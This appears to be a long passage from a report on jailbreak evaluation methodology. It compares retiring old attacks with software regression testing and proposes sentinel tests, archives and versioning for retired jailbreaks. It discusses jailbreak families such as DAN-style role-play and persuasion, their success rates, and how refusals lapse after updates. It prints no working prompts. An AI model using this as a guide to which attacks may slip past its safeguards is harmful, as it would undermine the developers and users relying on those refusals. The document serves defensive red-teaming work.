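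There is some evidence that weak refusals are more fragile. Kaya cites an experiment by Razan and Shivam in which compressing a model broke the refusals that had been weakest. It therefore makes sense to rerun attacks that almost worked on the old version. But rerunning only those would be risky, because an update can also undo refusals that looked secure. Until someone finds a reliable way to predict which jailbreaks will work again, evaluators should include attacks from every family, with some chosen at random.

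### Whether some attacks are gone for good

Some old attacks may never work again. A developer that trains a model to recognise harmful intent, instead of particular wording, may block a whole family of jailbreaks at once. The block might be permanent if the developer keeps that training and adds good filters to every product.

Xu and colleagues tested models on harmful requests that they were very unlikely to have seen in training. Newer models reduced attack success by 36.0%, only slightly less than the 40.2% reduction on the public HarmBench requests, so their defences weren't limited to familiar requests. However, attacks on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B still succeeded up to 63% of the time.

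Refusals may also be fairly consistent within a model family. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found smaller differences between generations of a family than between families. But it tested hateful content, not jailbreaks, and included too few generations for the differences to be statistically significant.

The strongest evidence that blocked attacks stay blocked comes from Timm and colleagues, who found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or in the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This is better evidence than a few refused prompts, but an attack could have started working again without changing the result if it stayed below their 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

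Two updates are also too few to show that a family of attacks won't work again. If every update had the same independent chance of letting it return, the 95% upper bound on that chance would be 78% after two updates without a return, and still 14% after 20. Real updates differ, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Testing a family of attacks on many successive versions of a model, including some built on new base models, would give more convincing evidence. Evaluators would need to send the original prompts and new ones that use the same techniques, some written by a capable attacker. They would also need to test the model with and without its filters, in several languages, and after ordinary fine-tuning and compression. If the attacks failed only when a filter was present, the evidence would support retiring them for products with that filter, but not for the model itself.

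## How software security keeps tests for flaws already fixed

Software developers have dealt with returning flaws for decades, mainly through regression testing, or rerunning old tests whenever a program changes. After fixing a flaw, a developer writes a test that fails if the flaw is present and runs it on every later version. Developers expect such a test to pass for years, so a long run of passes isn't usually a reason to delete it.

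Some software teams do shrink their test suites to save time, and researchers have measured what they lose. Companies that sell network security products also switch off detection rules based on age and severity. Both groups' experience is useful for jailbreak testing, but the comparison is limited because models differ from ordinary programs.

### SQLite's rule for fixed bugs

The developers of SQLite, a small open-source database engine, have an unusually strict written policy of not considering a reported bug fixed until they have added a test that would expose it. This policy has produced thousands of tests. By version 3.42.0, in May 2023, the project had 590 times as much test code as program code, although much of the test code is unrelated to old bugs.

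To save time, the developers typically run only a subset of the tests before adding a change to the code. This subset has about 304,700 test cases and takes a few minutes. Before each release, all the main tests have to pass on several platforms, and one set alone includes about 248.5 million checks.

Developers also use fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of strange inputs to try to make the software fail, much like an automated search for jailbreaks. SQLite's fuzzers have tried billions of inputs. Its developers keep a few thousand that made the software do something new, always including those that exposed a real bug, and the standard test command reruns all the saved inputs.

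In 2019, the developers replaced AFL, a fuzzer they had used since 2015, because better ones had become available. They kept the useful inputs AFL had found, so retiring the attack method didn't require them to throw away the attacks it had produced.

SQLite also remains in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. The service no longer finds old bugs in SQLite, but it occasionally finds a problem in new code. An evaluator who looked only at its results on the old code would call the service saturated.

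In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, Zhu and Böhme (2021) found that 77% of the about 23,000 bugs reported by the OSS-Fuzz service were regressions. The share rose from 20% for the first bug in a project to 92% after a few hundred, as fuzzing cleared out the bugs that had been there from the start. But they counted any bug introduced by a code change as a regression, whether or not anyone had fixed it before. The result is therefore a strong argument for testing every new version, but a weaker one for keeping any particular old test.

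### Three fixes that disappeared

Fixed flaws do sometimes return. Each of the three below followed the full pattern of a resurgence.

| Flaw | Fixed | Lost | Fixed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login timer in OpenSSH | 2006, version 4.4p1 | Version 8.5p1, after a code change in October 2020 | 2024, version 9.8p1 |
| "SockPuppet" in Apple's iOS | May 2019, iOS 12.3 | July 2019, iOS 12.4 | August 2019, iOS 12.4.1 |
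| "LightSpeed" in Apple's iOS | iOS 12 | iOS 13 | 2020, after a public attack on iOS 13.5 |

#### The OpenSSH login timer

Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to servers remotely. By default, the server gives each visitor two minutes to log in. When the time runs out, an alarm interrupts whatever the server is doing. In the flawed versions, the server then ran code that is unsafe to run in the middle of another task. An attacker with very good timing could exploit this to take control of the machine. The 2006 fix made the server exit immediately instead.

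According to *regreSSHion* (2024), an advisory from Qualys, the security company that discovered the flaw had returned, a change to OpenSSH's logging code accidentally removed the protection against the 2006 flaw, CVE-2006-5051. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities lists the returned flaw separately, as CVE-2024-6387.

*Followup on Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem* (Malmgren, 2025) reproduces an email in which Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, took responsibility for the mistake. While merging a change of about 500 lines into the version of OpenSSH for systems such as Linux, he lost two lines that only that version needed. Other developers review nearly all substantial changes to OpenSSH before they are accepted, but nobody reviews the code again after it is merged into that version.

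OpenSSH has regression tests that anyone can run with a short command, as its *Call for testing* for version 10.1p1 explains. But evidently no test caught the missing lines before the release of version 8.5p1, or in the more than three years before Qualys reported the problem.

Replaying the attack on each new version would probably have missed the flaw too. Even with a refined method, Qualys needed about 10,000 tries on average to hit the right moment, so a single try per version would have had roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance of exposing the flaw. For a 95% chance, a tester would have needed about 30,000 tries, or ten hours at Qualys's fastest rate.

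Those figures also apply only to a tester as skilled as Qualys. The company first practised on versions from before the 2006 fix. On the oldest of these, its early attempts failed, but an improved method succeeded after about a month, and better timing then cut the average to about a week. Qualys knew of nobody who had exploited the 2006 flaw before. A maintainer who kept tests only for attacks that people had used would have had no reason to keep one for this flaw.

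Testing the fix itself would have been far easier. A tester could let the login time run out and check whether the server exits at once, as the protected versions did, or first tries to write to the system log, as the flawed ones did. This test would take about two minutes, give the same result nearly every time, and require no attack.

In a 2021 bug report, an OpenSSH developer wrote that he didn't understand why "this condition did not exist previously". The security researcher Solar Designer later pointed to this report and guessed that the lost fix was the reason (Openwall, 2024). If he was right, a failing test labelled with the 2006 flaw would have given the developer the answer in 2021.

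#### Two flaws in iOS

Williamson (2019), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, describes the flaw later named SockPuppet. The flaw was in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and had affected Apple's devices for more than five years. Williamson reported it to Apple in March 2019 and published a working attack in July, after Apple had fixed it.

SC Magazine's *iOS 12.4 update reintroduced old bug enabling jailbreak for current devices* reports that Apple fixed the flaw on 13 May and brought it back with an update on 22 July. A researcher known as Pwn20wnd noticed and published a jailbreak, which on a phone means a way to remove the maker's restrictions. Apple fixed the flaw again on 26 August, so for most or all of the 35 days after the July update, anyone could find a working attack on the newest version of iOS.

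The entry in Apple's *About the security content of iOS 12.4.1* (2019) gives the original vulnerability number and credits Williamson but doesn't mention the earlier fix, so a reader of that entry alone could easily mistake the flaw for a new one.

Running Williamson's test program on iOS 12.4 before its release would very likely have caught the regression. The program was reliable, and it crashed an old iPhone running iOS 9.2 as soon as Williamson tried it. Williamson also argues that if Apple had published its source code more often, he could have run his fuzzer on each update and caught the regression immediately. A fuzzer he had submitted to Google's Chrome found only three bugs at first but later found 95 regressions in stability and security.

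LightSpeed was harder to detect. In the original flaw, two parts of the kernel could both release the same piece of memory. Apple's fix in iOS 12 skipped the release in the risky cases, which stopped the attack but left some memory permanently in use. In iOS 13, Apple fixed this memory leak but brought back the flaw. Azad (2020), also of Project Zero, points out that Apple's first fix never addressed the underlying confusion over which part of the code should release the memory.

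Azad discovered this after a group released a new iPhone jailbreak in May 2020. He suspected LightSpeed and ran the original test program, but nothing happened in the first minute, so he began to think the flaw was a variant. Changing one step made the program work within seconds. He later found that the original also worked if he left it running long enough.

He concludes that simple regression tests would have found the flaw, and that the two cases strongly suggest Apple wasn't running effective ones for these bugs. That is an outsider's inference, but a reasonable one, since both flaws were famous and had public test programs. His experience also shows that the length of the test matters, because a vulnerable phone would have passed a test that ran the original program for only a minute.

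### What developers lose by shrinking a test suite

Large test suites can take hours to run, so researchers have developed ways to remove tests that seem redundant. A common method records which lines of the program each test runs, then keeps a smaller set of tests that together run all the same lines. However, two tests can run the same lines but detect different faults, so removing one can leave a fault undetected.

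Early experiments suggested that this risk was small, with average losses of about 7% or less in the ability to detect faults. But Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues (2002) found that reduction could "severely" compromise that ability. On a standard collection of programs, more than half of their 1,000 reduced suites lost over 50% of their ability to detect faults, and some lost all of it. On another program, the average loss was only 8.9%, compared with 18.1% when they removed the same number of tests at random.

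Differences in how hard the faults were to detect probably explain part of the disagreement. Rothermel and colleagues used only faults that fewer than a quarter of the tests could detect, whereas in one of the earlier experiments only 41% of the faults were that hard to find. Removing half of the tests does little harm if nearly all of them can detect a fault, but a fault that only one test can detect will be missed if that test is removed.

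These experiments mostly used faults that researchers had inserted on purpose. Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*, used failures that developers had encountered in their normal work. They collected records from 32 open-source Java projects, including 1,478 builds (attempts to assemble and test a new version) in which at least one test had failed. They went back to earlier points in each project's history, reduced the test suite as a developer might have done at the time, and checked which later failures the smaller suite would have missed:

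failed-build detection loss = failed builds in which the smaller suite misses a fault ÷ all failed builds

When several tests fail in one build, the records don't show whether the failures have the same cause. In one project, nine tests failed at once, and the smaller suite included only one of them. All nine failures came from a single fault, which a developer repaired by changing one line, so the one remaining test would have been enough to catch it. In another build, the only failing test was one that the smaller suite had dropped, so the developers would have had no warning.

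The researchers couldn't inspect every failure by hand, so they calculated the loss under different assumptions. The table shows the range of losses across four reduction methods under the most optimistic and most pessimistic assumptions.

| What the smaller suite had to preserve | Average share of tests kept | Loss if one failing test reveals every fault | Loss if every failing test has its own fault |
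|---|---|---|---|
| The lines of code that the tests run | 51.9% | 21.3–26.1% | 45.2–52.2% |
| The artificial faults that the tests detect | 61.1% | 10.5–13.1% | 34.3–36.2% |

These figures leave out builds in which only newly added tests failed. Counting those builds lowers the minimum loss to 9.5%.

The developers would have had little warning of losses this large. The reduced suites that preserved line coverage detected only 2.7% fewer artificial faults in the current version than the full suites did. This gap in fault detection is a different measure from missed builds, and it predicted them poorly, with an R² of at most 0.25 (1 is a perfect fit, and the researchers were looking for at least 0.7). The size of the reduction was a better predictor, with an R² of up to 0.45. A suite's record of missed failures was the best, at 0.57, but a developer can calculate that only by continuing to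 run the full suite for a while.

The time since a suite was reduced did not predict how much it would miss, either. The researchers expected the smaller suites to miss more as the software changed, which would have let developers reduce a suite and restore the full one later. Under the most pessimistic assumption, the loss grew over time in 11 projects, shrank in nine and stayed level in eight.

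In hindsight, the developers could have kept only about 20% of the tests and missed nothing. But Shi and colleagues found no reliable way to identify that 20% in advance. Sheng and Lu similarly struggled to predict which correct answers a model update would undo.

### Skipping a test when it costs more than it saves

*The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality* (Herzig, Greiler and colleagues, 2015) describes a different approach, a Microsoft system that skips a test when it estimates that running the test would cost more than skipping it. Running a test uses machine time and may produce a false alarm that someone has to investigate, while skipping it may let through a fault that is more expensive to repair later. In a replay of past development of three Microsoft products, the system cut the number of test runs by about half without a substantial loss of quality.

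Comparing a test's cost with the losses it is expected to prevent seems a better way to decide whether to run it than checking whether it has failed recently, because the comparison accounts for how serious a missed flaw would be. Suppose a test has a 1-in-1,000 chance of catching a flaw that would cost $1 million. Running it saves $1,000 on average, so it is worth running if it costs less than that, even though it will almost always pass.

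The estimates are the difficult part. Microsoft had long records of which tests had found real faults and how much delays cost, but a security team may have to guess both the chance that an old flaw will return and the damage it would do. If the team estimates the chance from past failures alone, it will put the chance at zero for any flaw that has never returned, and the system will always skip that flaw's test.

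### Rules that switch off old detections

An intrusion-detection system scans network traffic for signs of known attacks, which are described in rules. Each active rule takes some processing time, and too many can slow the network or produce false alarms. Cisco Talos, the security group that writes rules for the widely used system Snort, publishes criteria for choosing which rules to switch on.

Talos offers several ready-made policies. Its balanced policy generally includes rules for vulnerabilities that score at least 9 out of 10 for severity and date from the current year or the two before it. It also includes some kinds of rule regardless of age, such as those that detect traffic from malware. Stricter policies also cover older and less severe vulnerabilities. Rules outside a policy remain in the collection, and customers can switch them on.

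A tier 9 label in garak could mean any of several things, but a Snort customer can usually work out why a rule is off from the vulnerability's date and score, and can disagree if their network has old equipment. Snort's criteria are easy to understand, but that doesn't make age a good measure of danger.

Attackers continue to use old vulnerabilities. Since November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and some of those vulnerabilities date from 2002. The catalogue records when CISA added each entry, not when the attacks happened, so it can't show how many vulnerabilities attackers started using again after a quiet period.

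The *2025 Mass Internet Exploitation Report* from GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, offers more direct evidence that 40% of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited in 2024 were at least four years old. All of those would exceed the balanced policy's age limit, though some of the rules for them might qualify in another way. GreyNoise sells data about this kind of attack, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that old vulnerabilities matter. Its sensors also record attempted attacks, many of which would fail against an up-to-date machine.

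Unlike the attacks on OpenSSH and iOS, these old attacks mostly work because the owners of some machines have never installed the software maker's fix, which is still in place. The closest equivalent for language models is an old model that people still run after its developer has released a safer one. This is especially likely with downloadable models, because the developer can't withdraw every copy. CISA's and GreyNoise's evidence therefore supports keeping old attacks to test systems that still use old models, but it doesn't show how often a new model loses a defence.

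Switching off a detection rule is riskier in one respect than retiring a jailbreak test. The rule may be the only thing protecting an unpatched machine, whereas retiring a test doesn't change whether the model refuses the old jailbreak.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

The most obvious difference is that testing a language model takes far more computation. SQLite's developers can run 304,700 test cases in a few minutes on an ordinary computer. Of the attacks Xu and colleagues measured, the one that used the fewest tokens averaged about 900 per prompt. At that rate, sending a model 304,700 prompts would take about 274 million tokens before anyone judged the responses. A company releasing a major model could afford that, but probably wouldn't want to repeat it after every small change. It would still make sense to run a quick test routinely and a full test before release,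 as SQLite does, but with far fewer test cases.

Most software tests also give a clear pass or fail, and the same result each time, so a developer can refuse to release a program until every test passes. The same rule would be impractical for a large set of jailbreaks. If 1,000 prompts each had an independent 0.1% chance of success, a single run would have a 63% chance of at least one success, even if the model hadn't changed.

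This difference is smaller for the flaws that came back. The attacks on OpenSSH and LightSpeed both depended on timing, so they often failed even on vulnerable systems, just as a jailbreak may fail several times before it works. A software tester who took a few failed attempts as proof that the flaw was fixed would have made the same mistake as an evaluator who takes five refusals as proof that a jailbreak no longer works.

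The OpenSSH developers could have avoided the problem by testing the fix directly, but model developers rarely have that option. Nobody can identify the specific weights in a model that block DAN. A developer can check directly that a filter is running or that a system prompt still includes an instruction, but when a refusal comes from training, the only dependable test at present is to send prompts and read the replies.

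A programmer can also often work out which parts of a program a change affects and run only the tests for those parts. This method can miss flaws, as it might have when a change to OpenSSH's logging removed a protection from its login timer. Developers can't narrow down the tests this way after retraining a model, so the argument for rerunning old tests is stronger for models than for programs, although tests of models cost more.

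The research on smaller test suites is a warning for jailbreak evaluations, but there is no reason to expect a reduced jailbreak suite to miss the same share of failures as a reduced suite for a Java project. Shi and colleagues show that tests can look redundant on today's version of the software and still detect different faults later. Similarly, two jailbreaks with nearly the same wording could both fail today, and only one of them could succeed against the next model.

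Rerunning an exact copy of an old attack is also less informative for a model than for ordinary software. If a programmer fixed a flaw by blocking only the input in the public test, a colleague could read the code and see that the fix was inadequate, but nobody can tell from a model's weights whether training on a published jailbreak has left much the same weakness. The original prompt is still worth keeping, because its success on a new model would be clear evidence of a lost defence.

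## Ways to retire an attack and still notice its return

SQLite's developers run small tests often and full tests occasionally. Jailbreak evaluators can follow this example by leaving retired attacks out of the score but still testing them as often as they can afford. The table compares four ways to do this, from cheapest to most expensive, using the six static disguises in Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* as an example.

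| What evaluators do | Attempts on each model tested | What they would notice | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the attack and its past results in an archive | 0 | Nothing, until someone reruns the attack | Every return |
| Rerun a small sample of each disguise on every release (a sentinel test) | 354 | Most returns at a success rate of 5% or more | Rarer successes |
| Rerun one disguise in full on each release, in rotation | 7,826 | Even rare successes with that disguise | The return of any other disguise, for up to five releases |
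| Rerun everything after a large change | 46,956 | Even rare successes with any disguise | A return after a change that seemed small |

Evaluators can combine these options, and all of them depend on the archive.

### What to keep in the archive

A written description of an attack is a poor substitute for its code. Fang and colleagues had their AI agents rebuild five attacks with and without the original researchers' code. The versions based on the papers alone succeeded 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 86.3% for those that also used the code. For one complicated attack, the difference was almost 49 percentage points. The team chose some of the five because it had already reproduced them well with the code, so the average benefit of having the code may be smaller for other attacks.

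An evaluator who deleted the code and later rebuilt the attack from its paper could therefore produce a weak copy and wrongly conclude that a new model still blocked the attack. The success rates of the 30 attacks that Fang's team rebuilt differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, and by as much as 20. Anyone who rebuilds an attack should first run it on an old model to get a new baseline.

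The agents took only 28 minutes on average to rebuild each attack, so losing a published attack's code isn't a disaster. But nobody can recover the exact prompts, settings and replies from a paper, so the archive should include them, along with a copy of the judge if its licence allows.

### How large a sentinel test should be

A sentinel test needs enough prompts to make at least one success likely if the attack has returned. The formula for the upper bound in a test with no successes also gives the number of prompts, *n*, needed for a 95% chance of detecting a success rate of *p*:

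*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Success rate the evaluator wants to detect | Independent prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

Franco never ran the static disguises on Claude Fable 5.1. If they had become 18 times as effective there, as persuasion did, they would have succeeded about 0.65% of the time. A sample of 598 prompts would then have had a 98% chance of including a success, at 1.3% of the cost of a full run. A sample of 59 would have had only a 32% chance.

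Sampling each disguise separately helps detect an increase confined to one of them. Suppose the whole increase had come from DAN-style role-play, which would then have succeeded about 3.8% of the time. A sample of 59 role-play prompts would have had a 90% chance of revealing it. But 59 prompts spread across all six disguises would have included only about ten role-play prompts, reducing the chance to about 32%. Using 59 prompts for each disguise requires 354 in total.

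The judge's errors also affect how many prompts the test needs. The judge that Maple and colleagues used missed 16.4% of harmful responses, so an evaluator using it would need 71 prompts instead of 59, or 716 instead of 598. At its overall error rate, the judge would also wrongly flag about 22 of 59 safe replies. Clear refusals are probably easier to judge than that rate suggests, but someone should still read every flagged reply before announcing that an attack has returned.

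Some retired attacks still work occasionally, so a single success may not mean that an attack has returned. Persuasion succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1. A sample of 59 prompts would have had a 22% chance of including a success on Fable 5 and a 99% chance on Fable 5.1. Waiting for two successes before investigating would have lowered the chance of an alarm to 3% on Fable 5 and 95% on Fable 5.1. However, this stricter rule requires more prompts to detect smaller increases. Detecting a 5% rate takes 93 prompts instead of 59.

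When the model that writes the prompts has also changed, as it had for Fable 5.1, evaluators should send the new prompts to the old version of the model being tested too.

### Rotation and full reruns

A small sample can miss an attack that works again on only a few kinds of request. About two of 59 randomly chosen requests from Franco's collection would concern intellectual property, while a full run of one disguise would include about 300 such requests. An evaluator could run a different disguise in full on each release and cover all six in six releases.

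The drawback is that an attack could start working again just after its turn and go unnoticed for the next five releases. An attack that worked again in only one release would have a five-in-six chance of being missed entirely. Mitra found a similar pattern in the Gemma models, where only the third of four generations showed a marked rise in vulnerability. Sentinel tests on every release would reduce this risk.

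A full rerun makes most sense after a change that could remove many defences at once, such as a new architecture or base model, a different filter, or the addition of image input. But outsiders often see only a new version number, and even a minor-sounding one, such as Fable 5.1, can come with a large change. Outside evaluators could therefore also order a full rerun when several sentinel tests fail, or once a year regardless of the results.

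### Why exact old prompts make poor sentinels

A model may have learned to refuse the exact text of an old attack but still be vulnerable to the technique. On the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, machine-reworded jailbreaks worked roughly three times as often as the originals. An evaluator who reran only the originals would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the model was.

Old prompts can also succeed too rarely for a small sample to catch. When Mitra replayed attacks from earlier Gemma generations on Gemma 4, they succeeded 1.4% to 2.8% of the time. At 1.4%, a sample of 59 has a 56% chance of including a success. Many of those attacks had never worked on the model they came from, so a sentinel should use prompts that have worked at least once.

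Evaluators can run two samples, one of original prompts and one of fresh variants that use the same technique. If an original that the previous version of the model reliably blocked works again, the new version has lost a defence. If only the variants work, the developer has probably blocked the wording but not the technique. MLCommons makes a similar comparison in its general safety benchmark. According to *AILuminate* (2025), it periodically adds new prompts and looks for statistical differences between the results on new and old ones.

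*Jailbreak Distillation* offers a way to produce fresh prompts in large numbers. For single-message attacks, its researchers took these steps:

1. They started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. They ran four existing attack methods against four small open-weight models to create a pool of prompts.
3. They counted how many of the four models each prompt could jailbreak.
4. They kept the 500 most successful prompts and tested them on other models.

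On the other models, DAN prompts attached to HarmBench requests succeeded 27.4% of the time, about a third as often as the selected prompts. The researchers then made a second edition with no prompts from the first. The two editions ranked ten models in nearly the same order, disagreeing on about four of the 45 possible pairs (rank correlation 0.822).

Maintainers could therefore replace every prompt in a suite without changing the ranking much. But the researchers didn't test whether a new edition would reveal an old attack's return, and few or none of the 500 prompts might come from a retired technique. Choosing only the most successful prompts also left 22.5% of the harmful requests with no prompt.

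Maintainers could adapt the method by running it separately for each retired technique and keeping the best prompts for every request. They would also need to test the previous version of the model on each new edition, because success rates on the new prompts wouldn't be comparable with those on the old ones.

### Version numbers for a changing suite

When maintainers remove an attack, they should warn readers that scores from before and after may not be comparable. Inspect Evals, an open-source library of more than 200 AI tests, has a simple system for this. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the library with two other organisations (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*), and Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, 2026).

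Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* explains that each test has a version such as 3-A. Maintainers raise the number, called the comparability version, when a change could give the same model a different score. Examples include changes to the prompts, data or scoring, and bug fixes that affect results. Maintainers change the letter when users have to run the test differently, for example because an option was renamed. Removing an attack from a jailbreak suite would change the data, so maintainers would raise the number.

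Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning skills, as an example of the system. In February 2026, version 3-A dropped a competition that was no longer available, and a week later version 4-B raised the time limit. In the guide's illustrative scores, GPT-4o gets 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 gets 95.5% on version 4, but some of that difference could come from the extra time.

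The guide offers two solutions, both of which require new runs:

| Method | What evaluators run | Illustrative result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfilling | Old models on the new version of the test | GPT-4o 92.0%, GPT-5 95.5% | A rerun of every old model in the comparison, if it is still available |
| Freezing | New models on the old version of the test | GPT-4o 90.9%, GPT-5 94.0% | An extra run for every new model, with old code and data that still work |

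The standard errors are four to seven points, so none of these differences would be reliable. Freezing can also fail if part of the old test has disappeared, as one of the competitions did. If the old code survives, Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* shows how to find it in the project's history and install it.

If maintainers only remove an attack and have kept separate results for each one, they can backfill without running anything, by recalculating the old models' averages for the remaining attacks. In the earlier example of a suite with ten attacks, readers could then fairly compare 30% with 20%, but they still wouldn't know that a retired attack had returned. To find out, someone would have to run the frozen suite on the new version, or at least a sample of the suite, as a sentinel test does.

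A checksum, like the one garak prints with its overall score, also shows that two runs differ. Inspect Evals adds a changelog that describes each change and links to the code, so readers can judge whether the change matters for their comparison.

### A deprecation procedure and a sample record

San Joaquin and colleagues accompany their criteria for deprecating a benchmark with a procedure in three steps:

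1. **Assessment.** Maintainers regularly review scores, published criticism and feedback from users, then decide whether to deprecate all or part of the benchmark. When an outside body makes the decision, the benchmark's developers can appeal to a named contact and get an answer by a set date.
2. **Reporting.** Maintainers publish their reasons and evidence, a timetable, any alternatives, and advice on how to interpret past results. They also explain who may still use the old benchmark.
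3. **Notification.** Maintainers announce the decision where they originally published the benchmark, mark it as deprecated in catalogues, and contact the users most affected.

A government agency or industry group can follow the same steps if a benchmark's developers have abandoned it or refuse to act. The paper includes a partly fictional report that gives users of SWE-bench, a coding test, six months' notice.

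The procedure has no step for checking whether a retired test has become useful again. San Joaquin and colleagues also recommend that regulators discourage model developers from using deprecated benchmarks. This is reasonable for flawed tests, but for jailbreaks it could discourage the reruns that would reveal an attack's return. The procedure permits authorised uses such as research and legal investigations, and maintainers could add sentinel tests to that list.

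The record below applies the procedure to an invented attack called Lantern.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | Lantern, a single-message role-play technique in English |
| Decision | Excluded from the score from suite version 5; version 4 remains available |
| Reason | Almost no successes on current models |
| Models and dates | Models A3, A4 and B7, through their public interfaces with standard filters, 2–13 November 2026 |
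| Attempts | 600 different requests per model, one reply each; half with original prompts and half with fresh variants |
| Judge | A fixed open-weight model that caught 57 of 60 successes labelled by people; two people read every flagged reply |
| Last rates | A3 and A4: 0 of 600; B7: 1 of 600 |
| Check on the code | The same prompts succeeded 210 times in 600 on the older model A1 |
| Effect on the score | A4's average over the remaining nine attacks is 10%, up from 9% over all ten |
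| Archive | Restricted store, record 0412, with the prompts, code, settings, replies and judge; auditors can apply to the named contact |
| Retesting | 59 original prompts and 59 fresh variants on every release; all 600 after a new base model or a change of filter |
| Condition for return | One confirmed success leads to a full test; Lantern goes back into the score if it succeeds on more than 1% of requests |
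| Appeals | Anyone can submit contrary results to the named contact and will get an answer within 30 days |

The threshold for returning an attack to the score is a matter of judgement. One per cent might be too strict for an attack that produces insults and too lenient for one that produces instructions for a weapon. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for maintainers to dismiss an inconvenient result later.

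### Who should have access to the archive

An open archive could help attackers. The added risk is small for the DAN prompts, which anyone can already find. It is greater for unpublished prompts that still work on older open-weight models, because developers can't fix downloaded copies. Maple and colleagues treat every decision to publish as irreversible and consider the worst realistic harm. They look at how severe and widespread that harm could be, whether the content has a lawful use, and whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back. By that standard, maintainers might publish a retired prompt that produced insults but withhold one that produced weapons instructions.

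Keeping an attack technique secret offers less protection once researchers have described it in detail. Fang's team released its system's code and acknowledges that making known attacks easier to run could also make them easier to misuse.

Developers can also train on an open archive, so passing the test would be weaker evidence that a model resists the technique. But McGregor and colleagues recognise that keeping a benchmark private can make it less useful to science, and they don't think all benchmarks should be private. For retired attacks, maintainers could publish the less dangerous originals and keep the fresh variants secret, replacing any that leak.

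If an archive is closed, outsiders can't check whether its maintainers tested an attack properly before retiring it. Maple and colleagues suggest secure stores of evidence, timestamped submissions and review by third parties. Maintainers could also publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, so that a later auditor could confirm that the evidence hadn't been changed. A matching hash wouldn't show that the test was sound, and auditors chosen by the maintainers may not be fully independent. A public retirement record would at least give outsiders a specific claim to challenge with their own tests.

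Secrecy can also keep useful results from people working to prevent harm. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that separate results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish them in future releases.

### Paying for old tests and new ones

Evaluators who spend money on old attacks have less for new ones, which are probably more likely to expose weaknesses. Franco, for example, ran out of credit during one of the attacks on Fable 5.1. But a sentinel test of 354 static prompts would have added only 2.3% to the 15,652 attempts in the two attacks that Franco completed on that model. The percentage increase in cost would have been even smaller, because one tree-search attempt can involve many messages.

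Sentinel testing costs more as the archive grows. Testing 100 retired attacks with 59 prompts each would take 5,900 attempts per release, while using 598 prompts each would take 59,800, more than Franco's full static run. Maintainers can save money by running one sentinel test for each technique instead of one for every near-copy, and by using larger samples only where an attack's return would be most dangerous.

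Adaptive attacks are much more expensive to retest than static prompts. At the rates Xu and colleagues measured, trying LLM-Adaptive on 59 requests would take about 26 million tokens, while all 46,956 of Franco's static prompts would take about 42 million at the rate for a fixed template. For an attack like LLM-Adaptive, evaluators could send prompts saved from earlier searches to every new release and repeat the search only after a large change. They would miss some returns that only a new search could find, but they would have more money to look for new attacks.
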